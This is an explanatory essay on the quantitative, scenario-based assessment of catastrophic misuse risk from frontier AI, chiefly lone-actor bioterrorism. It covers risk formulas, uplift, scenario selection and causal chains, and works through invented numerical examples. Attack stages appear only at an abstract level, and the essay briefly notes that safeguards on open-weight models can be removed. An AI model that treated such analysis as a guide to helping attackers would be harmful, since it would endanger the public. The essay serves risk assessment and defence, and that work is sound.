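# Scenario-based assessment of catastrophic misuse risk from frontier AI

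## What a misuse scenario is and how it is used to assess risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of such a model, by a person or a group, to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. There are too few past events to be much help in judging how likely this is, so analysts have turned to a method from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. They write a risk scenario, which describes an attack as a sequence of events leading to harm and specifies the actor, aim, route and outcome. They then estimate how often someone would begin the attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow.

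In an invented example, four people want to kill as many strangers as they can and decide to use a biological weapon. They have some savings, a little scientific training and a subscription to a chatbot. To succeed, they must acquire a harmful agent, produce enough of it, avoid detection until they are ready, and release it in a way that reaches people. These steps form a causal chain, so a failure at any step ends the attack.

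An AI model's score on a biology test gives an analyst less to work with than a scenario like this one. In an example from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and evaluates AI models, a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52% on a virology test, more than any of the human experts who had taken it. That is probably relevant to the production step, and maybe to acquisition. But nobody can tell from the score how many groups like the invented one exist, whether they could put good answers into practice, whether the police would catch them, or how the release would go. The scenario at least lets an analyst ask which step the ability helps with, and how much that step was holding attackers back.

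The release is easy to forget. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had already made its chemical weapon. It then bungled the dispersal, and 14 people died where hundreds or even thousands might have, by the account in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

### The definition of risk and the working formula

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. The risk is the full set of triplets:

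R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They also allowed for one more entry, to cover every scenario that the analyst has failed to think of.

For a single scenario there is a simpler working formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it in their work for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management:

annual risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole chain succeeds × harm if it does

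Suppose, using made-up numbers, that groups like the invented one make an attempt once every five years on average, or 0.2 a year. Half of the attempts succeed at acquisition, and one in five of those succeeds at production. Half of the attempts that reach production escape detection, and four in ten of those end in an effective release. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the risk is 0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 4 deaths a year.

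That figure is an expected value, or long-run average. Its unit comes from its inputs. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, multiplies a probability per year by a loss in euros to get a risk in euros per year. A loss measured in deaths likewise gives a risk in deaths per year. In this scenario, an attack would succeed about once in 250 years and kill 1,000 people, so the average is four deaths per year even though no single year would see four.

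Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Suppose a second invented scenario succeeds once in 10,000 years and kills 50,000 people. Its expected toll is 5 deaths a year, a little more than the first scenario's. Together, the two scenarios have an expected toll of 9 deaths a year, but nobody could guess from that total that 50,000 people might die at once. Kaplan and Garrick would instead sort the scenarios by damage and work out how often the damage reaches or exceeds each level. Here that is 0.0041 times a year for at least 1,000 deaths and 0.0001 times a year for at least 50,000. Plotting these points gives a risk curve, and for catastrophic misuse people worry about the high-damage end.

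Murray and colleagues partly answer the objection. They calculate the product many times with different draws of the uncertain inputs, which gives a distribution rather than a single number and supports claims such as "an X% chance of more than Y dollars of damage a year". They concede that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those outcomes separately. The three-factor formula is best read as a way of organising the work, since reporting only its product leaves out much of the information the assessment produces.

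The formula also contains both a frequency and a probability, which Kaplan and Garrick kept distinct. A frequency is how often something would happen if the same situation were repeated many times, even if only in a thought experiment. A probability is a degree of belief. They explained the scale using a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, where a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower. The same person can then use that scale for events that happen once or never. The 0.2 attempts a year in the example is a weak estimate of a frequency. An assessor might think that anything from one attempt every two years to one every fifty years is possible, and would spread belief across that range. The fuller version of Kaplan and Garrick's definition replaces each single likelihood with a spread of this kind. This suits misuse well because the lack of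 data then shows up in the result as a wide range.

### Baseline risk and uplift

The risk from a group with no useful help from AI, four deaths a year, is the baseline risk. Murray and colleagues estimate it first, using historical rates, case studies and the judgement of specialists. Terrorists sought biological weapons long before chatbots existed, so the baseline is needed to work out how much of a scenario's danger comes from AI.

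Uplift is the change AI makes relative to the baseline. AI can raise the success rate of a step, the number of attempts, or the harm a successful attempt causes. For example, a chatbot might double the group's chance of completing production, and easier access to expertise might lead more people to try, raising the number of attempts by half.

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.2 | 0.3 |
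| Acquisition succeeds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Production succeeds | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Group escapes detection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Release succeeds | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Whole chain succeeds | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 4 | 12 |

The marginal risk, the part that AI adds, is 8 deaths a year. Better production alone would have added 4 and the extra attempts alone 2. Together they add more than 6 because the factors multiply. The two effects may also be linked, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks likely to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but leave it out of their calculations for simplicity.

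Help with any one step can increase the risk only so much. If AI made production certain to succeed and changed nothing else, the chain would succeed one time in ten instead of one time in fifty, and the expected toll would be 20 deaths a year. No AI model could increase the risk more than this fivefold by helping with production alone. Perfect help with acquisition, which already succeeds half the time, could only double the risk. The baseline for each step therefore matters a great deal, because the same ability helps an attacker much more at a bottleneck than elsewhere.

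Companies use the word "uplift" in a similar way when they review real cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on malicious use of its Claude models, describes uplift as how much more harm actors caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. After a real cyberattack, investigators can observe the harm done with AI but have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They have to estimate both for a biological attack that nobody has carried out.

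### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the source causes loss. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a large liner.

An AI model's ability to answer hard virology questions is a hazard in this sense. Murray and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety frameworks because the companies measure what their models can do, and capabilities are "only the source of risk". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a companion piece from SaferAI, describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of likelihood and harm. To produce that output, an analyst also needs to know how attackers behave, whom they would target and what steps would lead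 to harm.

Plenty of people have the expertise to carry out a biological attack, but almost none of them use it. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, and that biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This is a good reason not to infer risk directly from a model's test score, but a weaker reason to relax about AI, because the same article reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive. Few people have had both. How often AI would bring the two together depends as much on how often people attempt attacks as on any model's knowledge of biology.

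Some developers now structure their own assessments this way. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic begins its chapter on the production of known chemical and biological weapons with a threat model, an account of who might attack and how. It then describes what its models can do, what safeguards it has in place and how large it judges the remaining risk to be.

### Assessment scenarios, planning scenarios and the order of work

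"Scenario" has an older use in strategic planning and crisis exercises that is easy to confuse with its use in risk assessment. Strategic planners imagine a few different futures and ask whether their plans would work in each. In a crisis exercise, officials practise responding to a story in which the attack has already begun. Neither needs probabilities. An exercise can be worth running even if its story is very unlikely, so long as it reveals problems such as a hospital with no spare beds or two agencies that cannot reach each other. Murray and colleagues mention a research programme on AI "scenario planning" at the organisation Convergence Analysis as related to their own work. Scenarios in a risk assessment need numerical probabilities, or at least rough likelihood bands, because decision-makers will use them to compare dangers. If an assessment includes a vivid planning story without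 its likelihood, readers will tend to overestimate the risk.

Murray and colleagues model risk in six steps. First, they define the scenarios worth modelling. Second, they break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of threat actors (the people, groups or states that might attack), the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage. Third, they estimate a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. Fourth, they choose key risk indicators, which are measurable results, usually benchmark scores, that can serve as indirect evidence for the numbers in the model. Fifth, they estimate uplift by asking experts what each number would become if attackers had an AI model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Sixth, they combine the estimates through Monte Carlo simulation, which draws repeatedly from the uncertain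 inputs to produce a distribution of results. They have tested this method extensively only on cyberattacks, and applying it to biological weapons was still an aim when they published.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The leading developers now restrict what their models will do in biology. Anthropic's stated reason is uncertainty about how much its models could help. Its September 2026 misuse report, quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), describes the company's 2025 models as well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, but the company writes of today's models that "we cannot make that same assurance". OpenAI began from a similar position. When it launched *ChatGPT agent* in 2025, it switched on its safeguards for "High" biological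 capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the safety document for a later model specialised in the life sciences, reports that the model met the High threshold in evaluations but fell short of the next one, "Critical". That is a stronger finding than "cannot rule it out", although a threshold of this kind still concerns capability.

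The public record contains no mass-casualty biological attack that AI made possible. Transformer wrote early in 2026 that none had happened, and *AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a webinar from the American research organisation RAND, still treats AI-assisted biological weapons as hypothetical. It is less clear whether anyone has attempted such an attack. Anthropic blocked several scientists whose work with Claude could have contributed to biological weapons, but it could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The lack of attacks is still some evidence about the risk. Murray and colleagues use it to set an upper limit on the risk in recent years, but that limit is of little use for years in which the models are better.

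In *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects a serious disruption within a year, possibly a real bioweapon incident. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same report that scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk. Steph Guerra of RAND points out there that no experiment can settle the matter, because testing biology "end to end" would mean letting someone build a weapon. Researchers can safely study only some of the steps toward a weapon and have to estimate the rest.

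## Choosing which scenarios to assess

An assessor has time to work through only a few scenarios in detail. Murray and colleagues found that a single risk model could take up to a month of part-time work from specialists in both AI and the relevant kind of attack, and few people have both kinds of expertise. Their scheme for dividing up cyberattacks produces 560 combinations, which would take one panel more than 46 years at a month each. The choice of scenarios therefore shapes the results before anyone estimates a probability. If no scenario involves a state attacker, for example, the assessment will miss any risk from states.

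### Dividing up cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues describe each cyberattack by its actor, its target and its vector, which is the type of attack. Where they can, they take all three from existing lists so that other assessors can repeat the work. The actors come from a five-level RAND scale that runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, which include finance, healthcare, transport and defence. For vectors, they start from work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. The lists give 560 combinations, or 112 pairings of target and vector for each level of actor.

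The assessor then uses five rules to narrow the list of scenarios. The historical prevalence rule favours attacks that the actors in question have often carried out, where data exist. The plausibility rule removes unlikely pairings, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target. The other three rules concern what AI changes. The capability rule favours scenarios that depend on the AI abilities expected to affect the risk most. The throughput rule favours attacks that AI would let people carry out on a much larger scale, even if each one were no more skilful than before. The novelty rule adds attacks that used to be impossible, such as using AI to try so many approaches so quickly that a previously adequate defence fails. Cybersecurity experts check the choices throughout.

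The first and last rules conflict, and Murray and colleagues concede that the selection tends to favor scenarios with historical precedent. Experts suggested to them that an AI agent might one day attack autonomous vehicles using AI worms. The five-level scale of attackers covers only humans, so none of the 560 combinations contains that attack, and no rule for pruning them could have selected it. An assessor who wants novel scenarios has to allow for them when drawing up the lists that generate the combinations.

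Murray and colleagues defend the bias by arguing that novel attacks probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, which is as far ahead as they look. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, but much less helpful for biological weapons, where historical prevalence provides almost no evidence about the risk.

### Dividing up biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets out a comparable scheme for biology. Righetti, who works at the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, sorts possible misuse by four features.

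| Feature | Options | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Non-expert individuals; highly skilled individuals; three levels of better-resourced group, the highest probably with state backing | Both kinds of individual, alone or in groups of up to five |
| Type of agent | Able to cause an epidemic; prepared for mass casualties without spreading; less destructive; aimed at crops; a novel global threat | Able to cause an epidemic |
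| Means of acquisition | Making it; getting it from a supplier; taking it from nature; stealing it | Making it |
| Route to harm | Deliberate release; accidental release; a threat used as leverage; other | Deliberate release |

Multiplying the options gives 400 combinations, and his scenario covers two of them. He left out the rest to study one scenario closely. The number of combinations he covers doesn't measure how much of the risk he covers, because the combinations differ greatly in likelihood and harm.

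He calls the scenario "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". The attackers are one to five people who intend harm and are not directed by a terrorist organisation or a state, though they may share its ideology. The invented group of four from the previous section would qualify, but Aum Shinrikyo had too many members. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, which includes COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu but not the 2001 anthrax letter attacks.

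He chose epidemics because of their scale. He estimates that the average epidemic causes about 300,000 deaths, within a range of 10,000 to 100 million, and assumes that a deliberate one could do similar harm. Raising the annual chance of an average epidemic by half a percentage point would then add 0.005 × 300,000 = 1,500 expected deaths a year. By contrast, he cites a count of nine deaths from all biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Other kinds of biological attack would reach even 1,000 expected deaths a year only if more than ten attacks a year each killed over 100 people. He doubts that this could continue for long once societies had reacted to the first few.

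One exception is a 1993 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that a large attack on Washington with an agent that does not cause epidemics could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti leaves this attack out because it would probably take industrial-scale production, which is beyond a lone attacker. His choice of agent therefore depends partly on his choice of actor, and this attack would have been hard to exclude if he had started with well-resourced groups.

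He chose lone attackers because they have the most to gain from AI. In the most explicit assessment he found, Rose and colleagues (2024) put the current chance of success at 0–5% for novices, 40–50% for somewhat capable groups and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. Perfect help from AI would less than double the skilled individual's chance, but it could multiply the novice's by 20 or more.

That argument shows where AI could multiply the risk most, but AI may add more risk elsewhere. To use invented numbers, if novices make 100 attempts and AI raises their success rate from 1% to 5%, there are four extra successful attacks. If capable groups make only 10 attempts and AI raises their success rate from 45% to 90%, there are 4.5 extra. Righetti's case therefore also depends on his judgement that AI in the near future would not do much for actors who are already likely to succeed. He may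 be right, but a group that fails half the time could still improve a lot.

Righetti suggests that his estimate "might be better seen as a lower-bound" on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given ability. He focuses mainly on AI spreading existing skills to more people, and much less on AI extending what the best experts can do. The same abilities could also help better-resourced groups, or people making chemical weapons. Including the risks he leaves out can only raise the total, because none of them can be less than zero.

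This is a lower bound because it covers only one scenario, and it holds only if the estimate for that scenario is sound. His 90% range for the annual chance of such an epidemic, given sufficiently capable AI, runs from 0.15% to 13%. If the true chance is near the bottom of that range, his central estimate of about 1% could be higher than the total risk from all biological misuse. The bound is also less reliable for the *increase* in risk that AI causes, because some people whom AI attracts to one kind of attack would otherwise have tried another.

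### Starting from the outcome or from the system

Righetti starts with a catastrophe of a certain size and asks who could bring it about. Safety engineers formalize this approach as fault tree analysis, which starts with an unwanted outcome and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Event tree analysis, by contrast, starts with an initiating event and works forward through its possible consequences. Working backward keeps an assessor focused on serious harm, but it will miss any outcome that nobody thought to start from.

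*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) works mostly forward from the AI system. Its method, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, divides the possible sources and sites of harm into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about a field such as biology. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act. Impact domains are the parts of society or nature where the harm would occur. Each category is divided into further levels, down to individual hazards. The lists at the lower levels are only illustrative, so assessors must add hazards that suit the system they are assessing.

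One technique for finding scenarios is to take each aspect of the system in turn and imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, while holding the others fixed. For example, an assessor might ask what harm would become possible if a model became extremely good at explaining why a laboratory procedure had failed, but had the same tools as before. A second technique is to look for harm from the system's mistakes as well as its successes. A third is to look for combinations of aspects, since a model with both expert knowledge and many tools may be much more dangerous than a model with only one of these.

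The method also lets an assessor work backward from impacts, because impact domains are one of its four categories. It favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues reply that this approach gives assessors a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. Both points seem fair, and they suggest starting with a quick, broad search and then assessing a few scenarios in detail.

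*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) shows how to set out a scenario before quantifying it. Chin describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. In the biological example, developers build and release a biological design tool, an AI model specialised for work in biology. A malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release an agent, which harms people. The flowchart also marks where safeguards could go, from limits on the tool itself to measures that would make a pandemic less severe.

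Chin presents this as one possible scenario and does not claim that it covers all the ways an attack could happen. A different problem is that Chin chose three of the paper's six risks, including biological and cyber misuse, because leading AI companies already test for them. Choosing risks this way will tend to make it look as if the companies are testing for the right things. Wisakanto and colleagues object to this habit of returning to commonly discussed risks.

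Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions: whether it is intentional, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failures, whether humans or AIs cause it, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the path to harm is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct. Chin classifies cyberattack and the category that includes biological weapons the same way on six of the seven. The dimensions therefore help separate misuse from risks such as environmental damage, but they help little in choosing between attacks. Chin also classifies biological weapons as mostly affecting those directly involved, which seems wrong because an epidemic could spread far beyond them.

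### Describing the attacker

A scenario also needs a more specific attacker than "a malicious user". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that pre-release risk work routinely leaves assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. Zhang's proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a threat actor by six attributes, each with several levels: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Developers would write down the profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before running a trial. This would make it harder to dismiss a worrying result afterwards on the grounds that it concerned an attacker nobody had in mind.

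Rating attributes separately can describe actors that a single scale describes badly. Righetti's five categories combine people, training, facilities and budget. He cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, yet it still bungled its attack in Tokyo. A profile with separate attributes could show that the group had plenty of money and much less skill. The label "state" is just as imprecise, since the estimates he cites for past biological weapons programmes range from $30 million for South Africa to $35 billion for the Soviet Union.

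Righetti's table omits time horizon, which matters most for open-weight models, the kind Zhang mainly considers. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, so their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. An assessor of such a model has to consider attackers willing to work on a plan for years, and cannot assume that the developer will notice them.

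Profiling makes the selection problem worse by adding more attackers to choose from. Six attributes with only three levels each would give 3⁶ = 729 possible attackers, before anyone had chosen a target or a type of attack. An assessor can use Zhang's taxonomy to describe a chosen attacker precisely, but still needs rules like those of Murray and colleagues to choose which attackers to assess.

### What a narrow scope leaves out

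An assessment that leaves out states omits a question that at least one developer has been unable to answer. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Assessing lone novices has little bearing on that question. A state programme already has trained staff and laboratories, so the important question is whether AI would let its experts do something they could not do before.

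A state or a large group can also cause harm without choosing to release anything. Righetti's table includes accidents and threats, and he cites a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to obtain biological weapons unless Russia freed political prisoners. A causal chain that ends in deliberate release leaves out both. That may be acceptable for an assessment confined to catastrophic misuse, but AI help that makes weapons programmes more common would also make accidents more common.

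Separate assessments of chatbots and specialised biological tools can miss the risk from using them together. A chatbot's developer may assume that a novice could not operate a biological tool, while the tool's developer may assume that only experts would try. Each assessment can then look reassuring even though a novice could learn from the chatbot how to operate the tool. Chin describes the evidence on chatbots alone as disputed and the risk from the combination as clearer, because together they could help with several steps of an attack. A set of scenarios should therefore include at least one in which the attacker has both a chatbot and a biological tool.

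If safeguards block the only route that an assessor has modelled, some attackers may also switch to one that nobody modelled. The assessor may then overestimate the safeguards' benefit by crediting them with the whole fall in the modelled scenario's expected toll.

### Double counting and the missing total

Overlapping scenarios cause the opposite error. Suppose that small groups make a total of 0.2 attempts a year, and an analyst writes one scenario in which they make their weapon and another in which they steal it. Making it succeeds 2% of the time, stealing it succeeds 4% of the time, and each success kills 1,000 people. If the analyst assigns all 0.2 attempts to both scenarios, the expected deaths are 4 and 8 a year, or 12 in total. But each group takes only one route. If three-quarters of the attempts involve making the weapon, the correct figures are 3 and 2, or 5 in total.

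The remedy is to divide the attempts among the scenarios before estimating anything else, which is easiest when every possible attack belongs to exactly one scenario. Existing schemes do not guarantee this. In Righetti's table, a group with $50 million fits the budget range of two categories, so an assessor would need to use staff or facilities to decide between them. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap, because strict boundaries could hide hazards that involve several parts of a system. Overlap is sensible when searching for scenarios, but an assessor has to remove it before adding up the results.

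Scenarios can also be linked without overlapping. If someone found a way around a model's safeguards that helped attackers in several scenarios, the expected tolls would still add up correctly, provided that each estimate accounted for the discovery. But a year with several successful attacks would be more likely than if the scenarios were unrelated, and the total would not reflect this.

Adding up the risks of the assessed scenarios gives only part of the total risk, even if the scenarios don't overlap. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate total risk, but found that experts could make credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so they chose depth over breadth. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but reduces the share of possible attacks it covers. An assessor who models 10 of 560 combinations also can't estimate the total by multiplying the result by 56, because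 the 10 were chosen for seeming unusually common or important. The rest are probably less risky on average, although a few could be far more harmful.

This matters when someone compares the result with a limit. Murray and colleagues propose working out how a modelled scenario relates to the broader category it represents, then converting the category's limit into a limit for the scenario. Suppose a regulator accepts 10 expected deaths a year from all biological misuse, and the modelled scenario accounts for 4. The AI model passes if that scenario makes up half of the risk, because the total is 8, but fails if it makes up a tenth, because the total is 40. The verdict depends on the scenario's share of the risk, which is usually much less certain than any of the estimates within the scenario.

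Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for scenarios that nobody has thought of partly addresses the problem of incomplete lists. It makes the gap visible, but putting a number on it is harder. Murray and colleagues face a smaller version of the problem within each scenario. Their calculations could include a "leak" term for routes to success they have not modelled, but they set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that it matters.

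### Signs of a badly chosen set

A useful way to check the scheme is to try placing known attacks and plots in it. An attack that fits nowhere reveals a gap, and one that fits in two places will probably lead to double counting. For example, the full scheme in Righetti's report covers Aum Shinrikyo, but the scenario he models does not. He says so and explains why, so readers can dispute his reasons. It is a worse sign when an assessment does not mention what it excluded.

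Variety can also be superficial. Five scenarios about a lone novice, each with a different weapon, may all depend on one assumption about how many such people exist. If that assumption is wrong, all five estimates will be wrong. An assessor would learn more by replacing some of them with a scenario about a state or a wealthy group, even if the estimates for it were rougher.

A set of scenarios is also suspect if every scenario depends on an ability that a benchmark already measures. Murray and colleagues start from the scenarios. An assessor who starts from the benchmarks instead will tend to leave out the parts of an attack that are hard to test, such as whether the attackers can avoid the police for several months.

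Sets of scenarios also go out of date. Murray and colleagues, who published in late 2025, justified their preference for familiar attacks on the grounds that they were looking only 12 months ahead. Anyone who applies the same set to 2027 models will need a new justification or new scenarios.

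## Turning a scenario into a causal chain

An assessor turns a scenario into a causal chain by starting with the harm and repeatedly asking what had to happen first. If the invented group of four has killed 1,000 people, it must have released the agent in a way that reached them. Before that, the group must have produced enough of the agent, and the police must not have stopped it. Before producing the agent, the group had to acquire it. The group also had to decide to attack, but the assessor counts that decision in the frequency of attempts. The remaining four steps are those of the original example.

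Working backwards helps keep out details that make the story more vivid but have no bearing on the deaths, such as how the four people met. The assessor also has to define success at each step. If one expert takes "production" to mean making any of the agent and another thinks it means making enough to kill 1,000 people, they might answer 60% and 20% even if they agree on the facts.

### When to stop splitting a step

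An assessor can always split a step further. Production, for example, could be split into finding somewhere to work, learning what to do and recovering from failures. Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting until an expert can judge each step and the chain captures all the ways AI could affect the scenario. They also have some rules to keep the chain manageable.

The causal chain should leave out any step the attackers could do without. If the group would like to publish a manifesto and has a 60% chance of managing it, adding that step would cut the estimated risk by 40%, even though the attack would kill just as many people without a manifesto.

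The chain should also count each failure only once, because counting it twice makes the final estimate too low. If an expert has already lowered the estimate for acquisition because the police catch some groups at that stage, a separate step for escaping detection must cover only later arrests.

Murray and colleagues also avoid steps whose outcome would change the attackers' later plans. If a group would plan one kind of release after producing a small amount and another after producing a large amount, the release step would have no single probability. The assessor could write two scenarios or define the release broadly enough to cover both.

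The last rule is not to split a step when doing so adds more error than it removes. This usually happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. For example, an expert could use records of how often skilled hackers get into a certain kind of network to estimate that whole step, even if the records don't include the methods used. If the assessor splits the step by method, the records no longer help much, and the list of methods will probably be incomplete.

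### How much detail is worth having

A detailed chain lets experts answer narrower questions. Murray and colleagues point out that these are easier because experts have less to weigh at once. The detail also makes it easier to see which step is holding attackers back, where a safeguard would help most and which uncertainty deserves more research. Benchmarks usually test narrow abilities, so they are easier to match to narrow steps.

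But detail can make the answer worse. An expert estimating a broad step can allow for methods nobody has listed, but not when the assessor asks only about particular methods. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer narrow questions. One might assume a slow, careful group when estimating production, while another assumes a hurried one when estimating detection. Multiplying their estimates would then produce a figure for an attack that neither had in mind.

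In an extreme case, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism used a chain of 17 stages, from the frequency of attacks to the detection of the release. In theory, this allowed as many as 350 million paths for each of the 28 biological agents it covered, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a National Academies review. Many paths ended early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them, but the agent with the most scenarios still had 192,928. Experts had to supply thousands of probabilities.

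The committee advised the department to merge stages and keep only those it needed for realistic results. It singled out five consecutive stages, mostly about production, that divided the attackers' decisions somewhat artificially. But it conceded that the detail might match the steps that the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center consider when they evaluate an attack. An investigator may want a long list of things to look for even if nobody can estimate the probability of each one well.

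Twenty years later, specialists still disagree about how much detail to include. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models. When data are poor, a detailed model may depend heavily on guesses and give a false sense of accuracy. For biological attacks, where data are especially scarce, it seems sensible to start with a few broad steps and split only those where AI might make a large difference.

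### The probability of the whole chain

Once the steps are settled, the probability that all of them succeed is

P(chain) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

where s₁ is success at the first step, s₂ success at the second, and so on. For the group of four, this was 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. The 0.2 is the chance of success at production *for a group that has already succeeded at acquisition*. It isn't the chance for all the groups that set out.

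The difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of all actors succeed at one step and 10% of all actors would succeed at another. If the steps are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on success at the other, 1% of actors succeed at both. But suppose that a tenth of the actors are skilled and the rest are not:

| | Share of actors | Succeed at each step | Succeed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
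| Skilled | 10% | 80% | 64% |
| Unskilled | 90% | about 2.2% | about 0.05% |
| All actors | 100% | 10% | about 6.4% |

Each step still has a 10% success rate overall, but about 6.4% of actors now succeed at both, more than six times the 1% expected if the steps were independent. This is because 80% of the actors who pass the first step are skilled, which raises the success rate at the next step from 10% to about 64%, and 0.1 × 0.64 is 6.4%. With a third step of the same kind, assuming independence would give 0.1%, while the correct answer is about 5.1%.

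Assuming independence can also distort an estimate of what AI adds. Suppose that a chatbot raises the unskilled actors' chance at each step to 20% and does nothing for the skilled ones. The share of actors who succeed at both steps rises from 6.4% to 10%. An assessor who knew only that the overall success rate at each step rose from 10% to 26%, and who assumed the steps were independent, would calculate a rise from 1% to 6.8%. This understates the risk both with and without the chatbot, but it makes the risk appear to grow almost sevenfold when it actually grows by a little more than half.

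The simplest remedy is to calculate the chain's probability separately for skilled and unskilled actors, then weight the results by the number of actors in each group. Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step for a particular kind of attacker, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Their method also lets a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, affect several steps.

AI itself can be a shared cause. As Jackson and colleagues observe, a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They report that most current risk models assume independence, which is "rarely justified". Accounting for dependence is hard in a long chain, which is another argument for short ones. The number of pairs of estimates that could be related grows much faster than the number of estimates. Five estimates form 10 pairs, 10 form 45, and 17 would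 form 136. Few experts could say how strongly each pair is related, and guessing would add more uncertain numbers.

An expert's errors can also be linked across steps, even for a single kind of attacker. Suppose an expert thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be nearly useless to attackers, giving them a 10% chance of success at each of two steps, or very useful, giving them a 50% chance at each. If the model is useful at one step, it will be useful at the other, so the chance of completing both is either 1% or 25%, which averages to 13%. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 30%, would give only 9%.

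Links between steps can lower the risk too. For example, producing more of an agent may make a group easier to detect. The probability of an attack may also be linked to its harm. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) gives the example of attackers who choose a more harmful agent. That agent may be harder to acquire, and if they succeed, the illness may be so unusually severe that it prompts a stronger public health response.

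### Two chains for biological attacks

Walsh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, divides a biological attack into five steps: forming a plan, acquiring what the plan requires, producing enough of the agent, preparing it for use as a weapon and releasing it. None of the steps is escaping detection, so the estimates for the five steps have to allow for the chance of arrest.

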